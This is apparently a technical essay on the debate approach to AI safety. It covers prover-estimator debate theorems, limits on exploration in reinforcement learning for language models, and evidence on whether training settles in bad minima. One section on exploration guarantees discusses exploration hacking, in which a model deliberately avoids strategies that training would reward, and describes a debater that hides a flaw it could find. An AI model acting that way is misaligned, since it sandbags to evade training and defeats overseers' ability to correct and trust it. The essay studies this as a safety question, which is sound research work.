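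The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.9 and the prover called that too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability of only 0.3 for the claim, the prover earns an average of 0.6 times the factor for that round. The estimator therefore loses whenever the prover can tell in which direction the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent.

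These rules address obfuscated arguments. For example, a dishonest prover might claim that a very large number is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both players can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but neither can find a factor. In older versions of debate, the opponent had to point to the false subclaim and usually missed it. Under these rules, the estimator only has to spread probability across the subclaims, for example by giving each of ten a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it cannot gain by disputing any particular probability.

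### Stability

An estimator could also spread doubt over the parts of an honest argument, which weakens this defence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A breakdown of a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the claim itself is misjudged with probability at most ρε, however the subclaims' errors are correlated.

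For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, an adversary must flip a quarter of the favourable studies. If the adversary picks that quarter at random, the verdict always changes, but each favourable study has only a 25% chance of error, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps, all of which must be right, has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can give the whole proof a 10% chance of error.

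The error in the theorem came from defining stability through conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the ones before it. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the earlier version, describes an estimator that could give its probabilities one subclaim at a time. The estimator now needs a probability for every combination of subclaims, and the bound on the estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten.

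Beth Barnes, who had first described obfuscated arguments, replied that the stability condition in that account was strong. As she read it, the condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The new definition allows such arguments, but has the drawback that a long chain of steps has a large ρ. Barnes also thought the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that it is unknown whether most questions have stable arguments.

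### Completeness and soundness

One half of the main theorem, completeness, guarantees that honesty is rewarded. Suppose some prover policy can correctly answer almost every question and all the subclaims it raises, using stable breakdowns. An honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on those questions, against any estimator.

The proof compares what the estimator gains from stating a wrong probability with what it later loses. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, suppose its opening probability is wrong by e. This gains it e/256 in the opening round. To avoid a loss in the next round, it must also misstate the probabilities of the subclaims, and stability forces the error in at least one of them to be at least a quarter as large. Rewards are four times larger in that round, so shrinking the error gradually does not avoid the loss. By the time the human judge or a change in the estimator's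 own answers exposes the error, the estimator has lost at least e/64, four times what it gained.

Soundness means that lying doesn't pay. For every prover there is an estimator, not much larger than the prover, that holds the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a small number, and the estimator's size grows with 1/η². This half doesn't require stability. If a prover can defend a true claim only with an unstable argument, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

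The estimator in this theorem can use the prover's abilities in its computation. In the discussion of the 2025 account, Irving took this to mean that, in practice, the debaters should be the same model or similar ones. He said a much stronger prover might well find arguments its opponent could not defend against.

### How close to equilibrium the players must be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two halves into a theorem about Stackelberg equilibria with the prover as leader. If each player falls short of its best by less than ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The theorem also requires stability and a prover able to answer its own subclaims, but each condition may fail on up to a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions.

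With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, the theorem guarantees over 90% correct answers. The power ρ^(d+1) is 4⁴ = 256, and 0.02/256 is about 0.00008. So each player must be within 0.00008 of the payoff it could get, on a scale where the final round alone can be worth almost 1. Each condition may fail on no more than one question in 12,800. Other settings, with the same 90% guarantee, give these tolerances:

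| Stability parameter ρ | Depth d | Largest shortfall allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.000002 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

The tolerance is so small because the guaranteed reward for honesty is small. At ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256, or about 0.004, while one that always lies can be limited to a payoff near zero. A training run that leaves the prover's payoff 0.004 short could therefore produce a prover that is never honest. Once the shortfall reaches about 0.002, the proof no longer limits the share of wrong answers.

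The safety case therefore needs more than the looser form of the optimistic view of large networks, which holds that training ends only at minima nearly as good as the best. A shortfall of 0.01 would be negligible in most machine learning, but here it is 128 times too large. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so debaters outside the tolerance might still be honest, but showing this would require another argument.

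Small rewards also slow learning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which is 64 in this example. Older recursive debate would need more, because an opponent guessing among ten subclaims for three rounds would find the flaw about once in a thousand debates.

### Constructing an estimator is not training one

The soundness proof uses online gradient descent, but it isn't evidence about training, because it holds the prover fixed and builds an estimator for it. The estimator starts with equal probabilities for all answers to every question. The proof then looks for a test, computed with the prover's help, that can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth on average. If such a test exists, a gradient step shifts the probabilities to reduce the difference, and the search begins again. When no such test is left,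 the prover cannot exploit the estimator.

The construction works because it adjusts the probabilities directly. The loss at each step is the absolute value of a linear expression in those probabilities (plus a constant), which is convex, so a standard theorem guarantees that the tests run out after a limited number of steps. But for questions of 100 bits with three subclaims each, there are about 10³¹ probabilities. Each step also needs the true answers, which debate is supposed to supply, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run".

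The proof shows that a fairly small estimator exists that would work. In the safety case, this supports the first of the three steps, that efficient policies exist at the equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that SGD on a network's weights would find such an estimator. The loss is convex in the probabilities, but the probabilities are not a linear function of the weights, so training could stop at a poor estimator even though a good one of the same size exists. The construction also keeps the prover fixed, so it has no bearing on cycling.

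### Updating the estimator more often

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers could train debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, and could use the prover's average payoff to check whether training succeeded. No method has been proven to converge to these equilibria for networks as large as language models. They recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that each of the prover's gradients comes from debates against a near-best response.

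The theory of leaders and followers supports this advice as a way to reduce cycling. The number of updates needed depends on how fast the estimator learns. In the game between A and B, if B has a step size of 0.1, five updates close about two thirds of its distance from A, and twenty close 99%. A debate with a language model would have no such simple rate, and the estimator could get stuck at a bad local minimum. More updates would not help then, and the prover would learn to exploit the estimator's repeated mistakes.

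The advice doesn't prevent wrong equilibria, since A settled at 0.96 even with a perfectly responsive B. It also doesn't teach the follower how to reply to unused strategies, which a Stackelberg equilibrium requires. At 0.96, B has learned only a single number, not the rule of copying A. If A suddenly tried −1.04, it would get 4.29 at first but only 0.31 once B had caught up, so the first result would overstate the new strategy's value. In debate, the first result could instead understate it. An estimator that had seen only glib arguments might give low probabilities to the first careful ones, and the prover would drop them before the estimator had learned to recognise them.

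## The view that untried strategies are the main danger

In supervised learning, someone supplies the right answers. Even if a model assigns the right answer a probability of one in a million, training still shows it that answer and makes it more likely. Debaters learn by reinforcement learning, which doesn't do this for a strategy the model never tries.

Suppose a winning argument turns up once in a million attempts and a run contains 100,000 attempts. The argument has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the run, and even a single win may not help much. If the update after the win makes the argument 10% more likely, the argument will still turn up only 1.1 times in a million attempts.

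A model can be slow to learn a strategy it rarely tries even without bad luck in sampling. Suppose a model chooses between a bad argument worth 0 and a good one worth 1, and starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the good one. Each argument has an adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number (the softmax rule). With a step size of 0.1, supervised training on the good argument reaches even odds in about 74 steps. Gradient ascent on the expected reward takes about five million steps, even if the gradient is exactly calculated rather than estimated from samples, because the gradient is proportional to the small probability of choosing the good argument.

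### What theory guarantees for policy gradients

Methods that follow the gradient of expected reward are called policy gradient methods. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, study the simplest case, a "tabular" policy that stores a separate logit for every action in every state. The gradient of the total reward V for the logit θ of action a in state s is

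∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a there. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward action a brings than the policy's average choice in that state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The gradient is small if the policy has little left to gain, but also if it rarely reaches the state or rarely chooses the action.

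Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy converges to the best possible policy, even though the problem isn't convex. The proof requires exact gradients, small steps, and some chance of starting training in every state. For debate, the last condition means that some training debates would have to start from each possible position, including positions just after a brilliant argument that the model would never have found. This leaves the model with much less exploring to do, and the paper leaves open whether convergence holds without this condition.

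Their example without such coverage is a long chain of states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the chain has about 600 states and the policy gives the right action a probability below one quarter in each, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹. Yet the policy falls at least 75 short of the optimum on a scale that ends at 601. A small gradient is therefore evidence of a good policy only if training also covers the states that matter. Algorithms designed to explore can solve the same chain efficiently, so the weakness is in the training method, as it is when gradient descent fails on parity.

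Good coverage doesn't guarantee speed. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state. Training starts equally often in every state, the policy starts with equal probabilities, and the gradients are exact. Even so, reducing the average shortfall to 0.07 takes at least about

(1/η) × N^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

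steps, where η is the step size, N is the number of states and c is a positive constant. The delay builds up along a chain of key states, where each learning time is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time two places earlier. If the first state took 1,000 steps, the third would take about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion, ignoring constants. The gradient formula suggests how such delays can grow. An action that looks bad while the rest of the policy is still poor loses probability, and the less likely it becomes, the more slowly it recovers.

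The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, largely avoids this slowness because its update for a tabular policy does not contain the factors d(s) and π(a|s). In the example with two arguments, it would reach even odds in about 138 steps. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO, a popular method based on the same idea. But the update uses the advantage of every action, including actions the model has never taken. An exact calculation includes these advantages, but in real training no one can estimate an action's advantage until the model has tried that action or something similar enough.

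Neural networks lose most of these guarantees. A language model can't store a logit for every possible text, so the same weights serve many situations, and the best policy may be one that the network can't represent. Even for simpler policies, which adjust only a linear function of fixed features, the bound that Agarwal and colleagues prove for the natural policy gradient includes a term that more training does not reduce:

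√(D × approximation error / (1 − γ)³)

D is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts there. With γ = 0.9 and an approximation error of one in a million, the term is about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10 when D is 100. When D is a million, the term is about 32, which is above the top of the scale, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Language models have an advantage over the agents in these theorems, because pretraining on human text makes many sensible arguments likely. How much this helps depends on whether reinforcement learning can go beyond what the pretrained model would try.

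### Falling entropy and the reward ceiling

Researchers measure exploration in language models by entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or parts of words). If the average entropy is H, e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. For example, e^H is 1 when one token is certain and 2 when two tokens each have probability 1/2.

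Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check. A base model is one that has had only pretraining. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Performance R closely followed the formula

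R = b − a × e^H

with a and b fitted separately for each model and dataset. Since entropy can't go below zero, the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a.

Cui and colleagues also explain that entropy falls when training rewards an answer that was already likely and rises when it rewards a rare one. In their runs, most of the rewarded answers were already likely, so rewarding them kept narrowing the range of answers the model would try.

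The same models could pass this ceiling with a different training method, though. Cui and colleagues repeated the training but restrained the updates that reduced entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which summarises their results in the training software's documentation, gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks. With the change, the 7-billion-weight model improved from 38.6 to 40.6 and the 32-billion-weight model from 45.8 to 52.2.

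Models can improve without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, kept the entropy of a 7-billion-weight model near its starting level by adding a bonus whenever it dropped too low. The model's accuracy on a maths competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. They also found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on a test of following instructions. Low entropy is therefore a sign that a model has stopped exploring, but it is a poor measure of how much reward the model is missing.

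Keeping entropy high does not fully solve the problem. Clip-Higher, a popular fix, allows larger increases in the probability of rare tokens. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that this prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall, and that too much entropy obscures the learning signal with noise. Entropy collapse also remains a problem in newer systems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

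A training run whose entropy has collapsed may be on a very gentle slope towards a better policy, rather than in a local minimum. Jin, Gao and colleagues describe entropy collapse as leading to "premature convergence to suboptimal local minima", but under softmax the gradient is close to zero for any policy that almost always makes the same choices, whether they are good or bad. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) likewise notes that low entropy limits the size of the gradient.

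### Does training find anything new?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training reduces the success rate per attempt to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%, even if the model's average score rises because it does better on other problems.

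The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. For maths, they also read the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for most of those problems.

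Yue and colleagues then trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A policy that reliably solved every problem the base model sometimes solves would therefore earn much more reward. No one has shown that the network could represent such a policy, but the trained models were still unreliable on many problems that the base model sometimes solves. Raising the randomness of a trained model's answers until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap between their pass@k scores at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of that gap.

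By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Gradient descent reached a better policy once the training data included examples of it, which fits the view that the obstacle had been a lack of exploration. But better exploration alone might not have been enough, because the stronger model's solutions may also have contained knowledge that the smaller model lacked.

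Results from ProRL, a method from Liu and colleagues (2025), suggest the opposite. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. ProRL controlled entropy and periodically reset the policy to keep the long run stable. The dispute continued in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

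Both sides could be right about their own experiments. Suppose a strategy needs two independent moves, each of which the base model makes once in a thousand attempts. The full strategy then appears once in a million attempts. If each move earns reward by itself on easier problems, training might raise its frequency to one in ten, and the full strategy would appear once in a hundred attempts. A long run on varied tasks could therefore discover a strategy that was too rare to find at the start, while a short run on a narrow set of problems might only improve existing skills. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. For a debater, discovering such strategies again depends on whether training rewards partial progress.

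### Training recipes with different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how reward grows with computing. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used, R₀ the starting score, and A the ceiling the run approaches. M is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For stable recipes, a curve fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, including for a 100,000 GPU-hour run.

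Different training recipes approached different performance ceilings. With an 8-billion-weight model, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe varied by only about 0.02. The change reduced a slight mismatch between the probabilities computed by the software that generated answers and those computed by the software that updated the weights. This shortfall had no obvious connection to local minima or untried strategies, so a low ceiling does not always result from a failure of exploration.

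Suppose a run starts at 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.52 and a B of 2. After ten times the compute it needed to make half its total gain, it would be at 0.518 and look finished. But the same base model trained with the correction might reach about 0.61. A flat reward curve therefore shows that one recipe has diminishing returns, but it does not show that the policy is close to a global optimum.

After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a single recipe, undoing any one choice hardly changed the ceiling. That makes it less likely that a good recipe's result depends on some small detail. All these variants could still have missed the same better policy, since they shared a base model, a set of problems and a general approach. Allowing longer answers and using a larger model each raised the ceiling.

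Many runs also stop well before their ceiling is visible. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford, and that several groups instead fit a formula with no ceiling, in which reward rises with the logarithm of compute. In the paper's tests, extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute for maths, but more variable for coding and planning. Even a good forecast of a recipe's results gives no information about strategies that the recipe never tries.

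### Exploration guarantees and the hunch behind them

A model in an ordinary local minimum misses better strategies by accident. Buhl and colleagues suspect that exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce, matters more. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* explains that in debate, a debater might be able to find the flaw in an argument but avoid doing so, which could lead to a wrong conclusion.

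The safety case therefore calls for an exploration guarantee, or evidence that a model is not missing large rewards from strategies it never tried in training. In its strongest form, the guarantee would show that no other policy would earn the model more than ε extra reward against its current opponent. An approximate global equilibrium requires this condition to hold for both players.

A model would fall short in the same way whether it was stuck at a bad local minimum, never happened to try a good argument, or avoided that argument on purpose. A developer with this guarantee would not have to work out which had happened or define what counts as scheming. A weaker guarantee that covered only strategies similar to those the model already uses could miss a very different and much better policy.

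Even the strong form would not be enough for debate without further conditions. Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward itself is wrong. A guarantee against today's estimator could also fail to cover a careful argument that would pay off only once the estimator had learned to recognise it. And the honesty theorem can require a shortfall below 0.00008, a limit that an untried strategy would exceed if it gained a full point in one debate in 10,000. Buhl and colleagues list several possible tests for missed reward, but say they don't know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap.

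They had no evidence for their hunch when they published it in May 2025. UK AISI's research agenda also treats it as an open question whether exploration hacking occurs in practice. The experiments on entropy and pass@k don't settle this question, because they show models missing rewards without any sign of intent. The fall in entropy that Cui and colleagues measured follows from how likely each answer was and whether it earned reward.

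A defender of the hunch could reply that accidental gaps may occur anywhere, while a model engaged in exploration hacking could deliberately leave gaps exactly where honesty is at stake. Stronger models might also be capable of exploration hacking even if weak ones are not, so its absence in current experiments would be limited reassurance. These are good reasons to take it seriously, but they don't show how likely it is compared with a local minimum. A developer who assumed the hunch was correct might look only for deliberate avoidance and miss an ordinary collapse in exploration, which experiments have shown to be common.

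## Do large models end up with worse solutions than they could have found?

Pretraining and supervised training involve no opponent and don't depend on what a model happens to try, so if either produces a poor result, the main causes to suspect are bad local minima and plateaus.

If large models often get stuck in bad minima, runs from different random starts should end at scattered losses, and training should miss some better solutions that researchers already know. If large networks have no minima bad enough to matter, runs should end at similar losses and find those solutions. If the main obstacles are hard problems and flat regions, runs may also end at similar losses, because they all fail in the same way. Similar losses fit both of the last two explanations, so researchers need a known better solution to tell them apart.

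### Agreement between random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and used the same collection of documents. On benchmarks where the models beat guessing, models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds.

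Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million weights. Their loss spiked during training, and statistics of their weights departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. That looks more like instability than settling into a bad minimum.

Scaling laws also suggest that separate training runs reach similarly good solutions. As models and their training budgets grow, loss usually falls along a smooth curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that researchers usually train only one model at each size. If each model ended in a random minimum with a different loss, the points would scatter around the curve. But the curve would be just as smooth if every run had missed the same better solution.

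Models with similar accuracy can also behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two models trained with different seeds gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question, using a score (Cohen's kappa) that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. If models chose each of four options equally often, a score of 0.5 would mean that they disagreed on more than a third of the questions. Some of this disagreement probably comes from small models guessing. But a debater's honesty depends on its policy, and two debaters with the same average reward could be dishonest about different questions.

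Some measures make runs look more alike than they are. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how strongly each model's layers resembled one another and found that the resulting patterns had correlations above 0.99 across three seeds. Two models could match on this measure and still give different answers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) instead compares the probabilities models give to each possible next token. It notes that two models' predictions could be almost perfectly correlated even if one model was much more confident than the other.

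### Runs that split into successes and failures

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 seeds at each model size, enough to see results that ten would probably miss. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could mistake that jump for a fixed size at which the ability appears.

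These failures aren't necessarily bad minima of the training loss. Single-layer models, whatever their width, added numbers perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer ones.

A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues separates the two matters more clearly. They trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could follow the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, or a shallow rule based on word order, and every question in the training data fitted both. In one experiment with six-layer models, most of the 80 runs with different seeds scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some scored 0%. Because both rules fitted the training questions equally well, the runs at 0% had found a different solution rather than getting stuck at a higher loss on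 those questions.

Their experiment with language models comes closer to showing that training missed a better solution. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with half a billion weights, then trained it on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 random resets for each mixture:

- With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't produce answers in the right format.
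- With 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would earn.
- Above 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or better.

The split at 10% remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the exam answers instead of counting correct ones, but the training loss formed a single smooth cluster. An average over all tokens can hide such a failure. If exam answers made up one token in a thousand, an extra loss of 2 on each would raise the average by only 0.002.

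The failed runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they could have been at a local minimum or on a plateau. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format consistently at 10%, but Zhao and colleagues trained it for five passes, so its size may not be the only reason it succeeded.

### Known solutions that training misses

The most direct evidence comes from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), in which Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the units first. With standard training, it got only about 1% of the products right. It learned the first three digits and the last, but never the middle four. About 81% of individual digits were correct, and this hadn't changed after 60 passes through the data.

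Another model with the same architecture reached 100%. Its training data at first included the intermediate steps, and Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens of them after each pass until only the question and answer remained. The architecture could therefore represent a much better solution than standard training found. Unlike the models that failed on longer additions, the unsuccessful multiplication model also failed on its own training examples, so its problem was optimisation rather than generalisation.

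The middle digits are hard because they combine the most partial products. For the tens digit of 12 × 34, for example, 1 × 4 and 2 × 3 add up to 10, which gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. In a four-digit multiplication, a middle total can include four partial products plus a carry from the digits before it.

Bai and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss, a second score that training also tries to reduce. It measured how far off two attention heads in the second layer were when predicting the running total at each digit. The two-layer model then learned to multiply with 99% accuracy, without any written working in its training data.

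They describe the failed run as stuck in a local optimum, but their evidence fits a plateau at least as well. The loss on the middle digits stayed flat even though those digits still produced gradients. This could happen at a true minimum, where noise in the training batches can produce gradients, or on a very gentle slope. The remedy also resembles the one for parity, where supplying intermediate results gives training a slope to follow.

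This experiment also shows that runs can agree with each other and still all be far from a global minimum. A 12-layer model got about 1% of products and 80% of digits right, almost the same as the two-layer model. Larger models don't always fail as badly, though. Bai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with two billion weights levelled off at 95%.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication looks harder than it is because of how the problem is usually presented. Wei laid out all the partial products on a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. The network learned the task from ten different seeds. After training on numbers of up to six bits, it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error.

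Wei's result is good evidence that the representation matters. But it isn't a better solution for the transformer Bai and colleagues trained, because Wei changed the architecture and supplied the correct next state of the grid at every training step. A transformer given the same grid learned the individual steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger numbers. That failure doesn't show that its training had stopped at a bad minimum.

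Other studies of arithmetic and algorithms have the same difficulty. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), overall accuracy stayed near 55% from 10,000 to 100,000 steps. A new method of writing out long division, combined with a four-stage curriculum, raised accuracy to 56–60% within 30,000 steps. The lack of progress with longer training could reflect either a local minimum or a long plateau, and the improvement came with new training data.

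*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies whether a model can tell if two points in a network of links are connected. Depending on its training data, a transformer learns either a correct algorithm or a shortcut based on how many links each point has. A model with L layers can solve the problem only when no connected points are more than 3ᴸ links apart, which is 27 links for three layers. On networks that exceed this limit, the shortcut may be the best the model can do, so a model that learns the shortcut has not necessarily missed a better solution.

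### Planted solutions

Experiments with teacher and student networks avoid this ambiguity, because the teacher's weights are a known solution with zero loss. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained students on teachers of 2 to 16 neurons and counted a run as successful only if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. Runs succeeded less often as the teacher gained neurons and more often as the number of inputs grew.

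Students did best when the teacher's neurons pointed in very different directions and worst when they all pointed within a narrow cone. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima once a student had two spare neurons, but Sandbrink and colleagues cite hard teachers that even students twice as wide rarely match, so adding a fixed number of spare neurons doesn't guarantee success.

In many failed runs, the point where a student neuron switches on had moved beyond all the data, which left the neuron dead or purely linear. More neurons ended up this way with the hardest kind of teacher. In other failed runs, every neuron still switched on for only part of the data, but the student settled at a poor fit.

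Many of these are true bad local minima, so they are the best support here for the view that such minima matter. The optimiser also affects how often training reaches them. For all three kinds of teacher, the success rate improved when the learning rate was raised for the output weights or lowered for the neurons' biases.

*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) makes an even more direct comparison by starting one student network near the teacher's weights and another at random. If the first ends with a much lower loss, the second has missed a solution it could represent. No one can yet run this test on AI debaters, because no one has the weights of a skilled and honest one.

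### Whether large runs reach a critical point

A training run that is still moving downhill hasn't stopped at a local minimum. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) presented evidence that weights can keep moving long distances through flat regions after the loss seems to have converged.

The gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient, might seem a better test than a flat loss curve. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, and its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. This had little to do with whether the run was near a minimum. Many layers feed into a normalisation step, which removes the effect of the overall size of their weights. In those layers a gradient step is at right angles to the weights w and increases their squared length by η²‖g‖², where g is the gradient and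 η is the learning rate (the step size). Weight decay of strength λ reduces it by about 2ηλ‖w‖². When the two effects balance,

‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ / η)

Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards zero near the end of a run. Cutting it to a hundredth of its earlier value raises the balanced ratio tenfold, although a real run may end before reaching the new ratio. The formula is for plain SGD, but Defazio derives a similar balance for AdamW, a version of Adam common in language-model training.

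Defazio then adjusted the weight decay to keep the balance constant. This removed most of the rise in the gradient norm and lowered the loss. The same network could therefore have reached a lower loss than it did in the standard run, but nothing suggests that a bad local minimum caused the gap.

Noise also makes the gradient norm a poor test. Large language models are often trained on each piece of text only once, and the next word is partly unpredictable, so each batch pulls the weights in a somewhat different direction. If the true gradient has size 0.01 and the noise has size 1, the measured norm will typically be about 1.00005, compared with about 1 at an exact critical point. Defazio notes that norms did often fall close to zero on older image datasets, where models were trained on the same data many times.

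The trend in gradient norms also varies with the training recipe. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the norms tended to increase with most optimisers under two common learning-rate schedules, but stayed flatter and ended lower under a third. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that the norm changed by only 25% after the initial warm-up in a run with AdamW.

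Slowing weights are also weak evidence that a model is near a minimum. *OPEN-1B* (2026) tracked the weights that determine where a model directs its attention. After about 120 to 180 billion tokens, weight decay and the learning rate essentially fixed how fast these weights changed. The weights therefore slowed as the schedule reduced the learning rate, which would happen whether or not a minimum was nearby.

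Developers often stop training while more of it would still help. The Chinchilla scaling law estimates how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training data. Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark scores kept improving beyond the amount of data it recommends, which in one case was 8.2 billion tokens, or 4,000 to 5,000 steps. A model stopped at that point would be undertrained rather than stuck in a poor solution. However, average loss can fall without every ability improving. In the multiplication experiment, the loss on some digits fell to near zero while the loss on others stayed flat.

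A different optimiser can sometimes reach a lower training loss without producing a better model. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu, 2026) compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature. When allowed to fit the training data closely, the quasi-Newton method reached deeper minima that SGD missed, but those solutions did worse on new data than SGD's.

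### Basins and paths between language models

Researchers also study the region around a finished model and the paths between separate models. Some early evidence for low-loss paths was weaker than it seemed. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that two large image models that Garipov and colleagues connected had started from the same pretrained model. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that straight low-loss paths usually exist only if the models shared an early stage of training or one model's neurons are rearranged to match the other's.

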